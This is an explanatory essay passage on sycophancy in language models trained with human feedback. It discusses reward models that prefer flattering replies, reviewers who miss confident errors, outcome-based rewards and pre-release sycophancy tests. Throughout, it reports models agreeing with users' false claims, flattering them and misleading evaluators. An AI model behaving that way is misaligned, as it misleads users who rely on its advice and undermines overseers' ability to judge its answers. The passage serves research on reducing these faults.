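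Fact-checking help should matter more when reviewers can't recognise the truth unaided. The misconceptions experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests how much a better judge could help. A deliberately sycophantic model wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception, and a reward model picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies picked by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The reward model therefore often picked a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

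Reviewers need more than internet access to get closer to that ideal. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in confident replies had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the students who approved wrong programs could run them. Neither study compared the same reviewers with and without help, so these results don't show that checking is useless. Reviewers also need enough time and a reason to doubt what they read, and a confident reply gives them less reason. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated reviewers and carefully combining several judgements.

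Judging an answer after its consequences are known addresses the root of the problem, because a reply that pleases the parent at midnight may look very different the next day. The strongest support comes from tasks with a known answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of for predicted approval, it became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

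Advice is much harder to judge this way. Most children recover from a fever whatever the chatbot says, so a good outcome is weak evidence of good advice. Long-term satisfaction isn't the same as a good outcome, because someone may stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes their side. OpenAI's two accounts give no evidence that its promised change in weighting works. Rewards based on several turns of a conversation can reflect more of an answer's effects than a single rating, but they still exclude anything that happens after the user leaves.

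Sycophancy tests before release have the clearest practical case, because the April update was released without one. They are also easy to repeat, so a company can run them on every candidate model. But they catch only the forms of sycophancy they test for. A model could stick to its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" and still praise a reckless plan.

The tests also need cases in which the user is right. A model that contradicts everybody would do very well on a test made up only of false claims, but it would also tell a parent who had read the packet correctly that the dose was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* distinguishes between valid and invalid claims, and a good test would use that distinction to reward agreement with valid claims and correction of invalid ones.

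### When feedback reduces the same faults

Human feedback can reduce some forms of sycophancy or increase them, depending on how developers use it. In the Anthropic data, people rewarded truthful replies as well as agreeable ones. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose among an earlier Claude's replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt the user's suggested answer or repeat the user's mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that used the same reward model to produce Claude 2, repeated mistakes became more common, as did biased comments on users' texts.

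Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and fine-tuning probably contributed to it. Dropping human feedback wouldn't remove the sycophancy a model had already learned from online text in which people flatter each other.

Targeting sycophancy directly can reduce it. Sharma and colleagues added a user request for truthful replies to each conversation, and the reward model then chose less sycophantic answers without being retrained. Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier fine-tuned models on artificial examples of disagreeing with users' false statements, which reduced sycophancy on new prompts without harming general performance. OpenAI's account of April 2025 is consistent with this, because the main reward signal had apparently been restraining sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence.

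Guidelines can use the same approach by naming the fault, as Project Lily's do when they tell reviewers to mark down flattery. This should work best for faults that reviewers can see in the text, such as an unprompted compliment. It will work less well for an answer such as "Yes, half a tablet should be fine", which looks like flattery only to a reviewer who knows the dose might be wrong.
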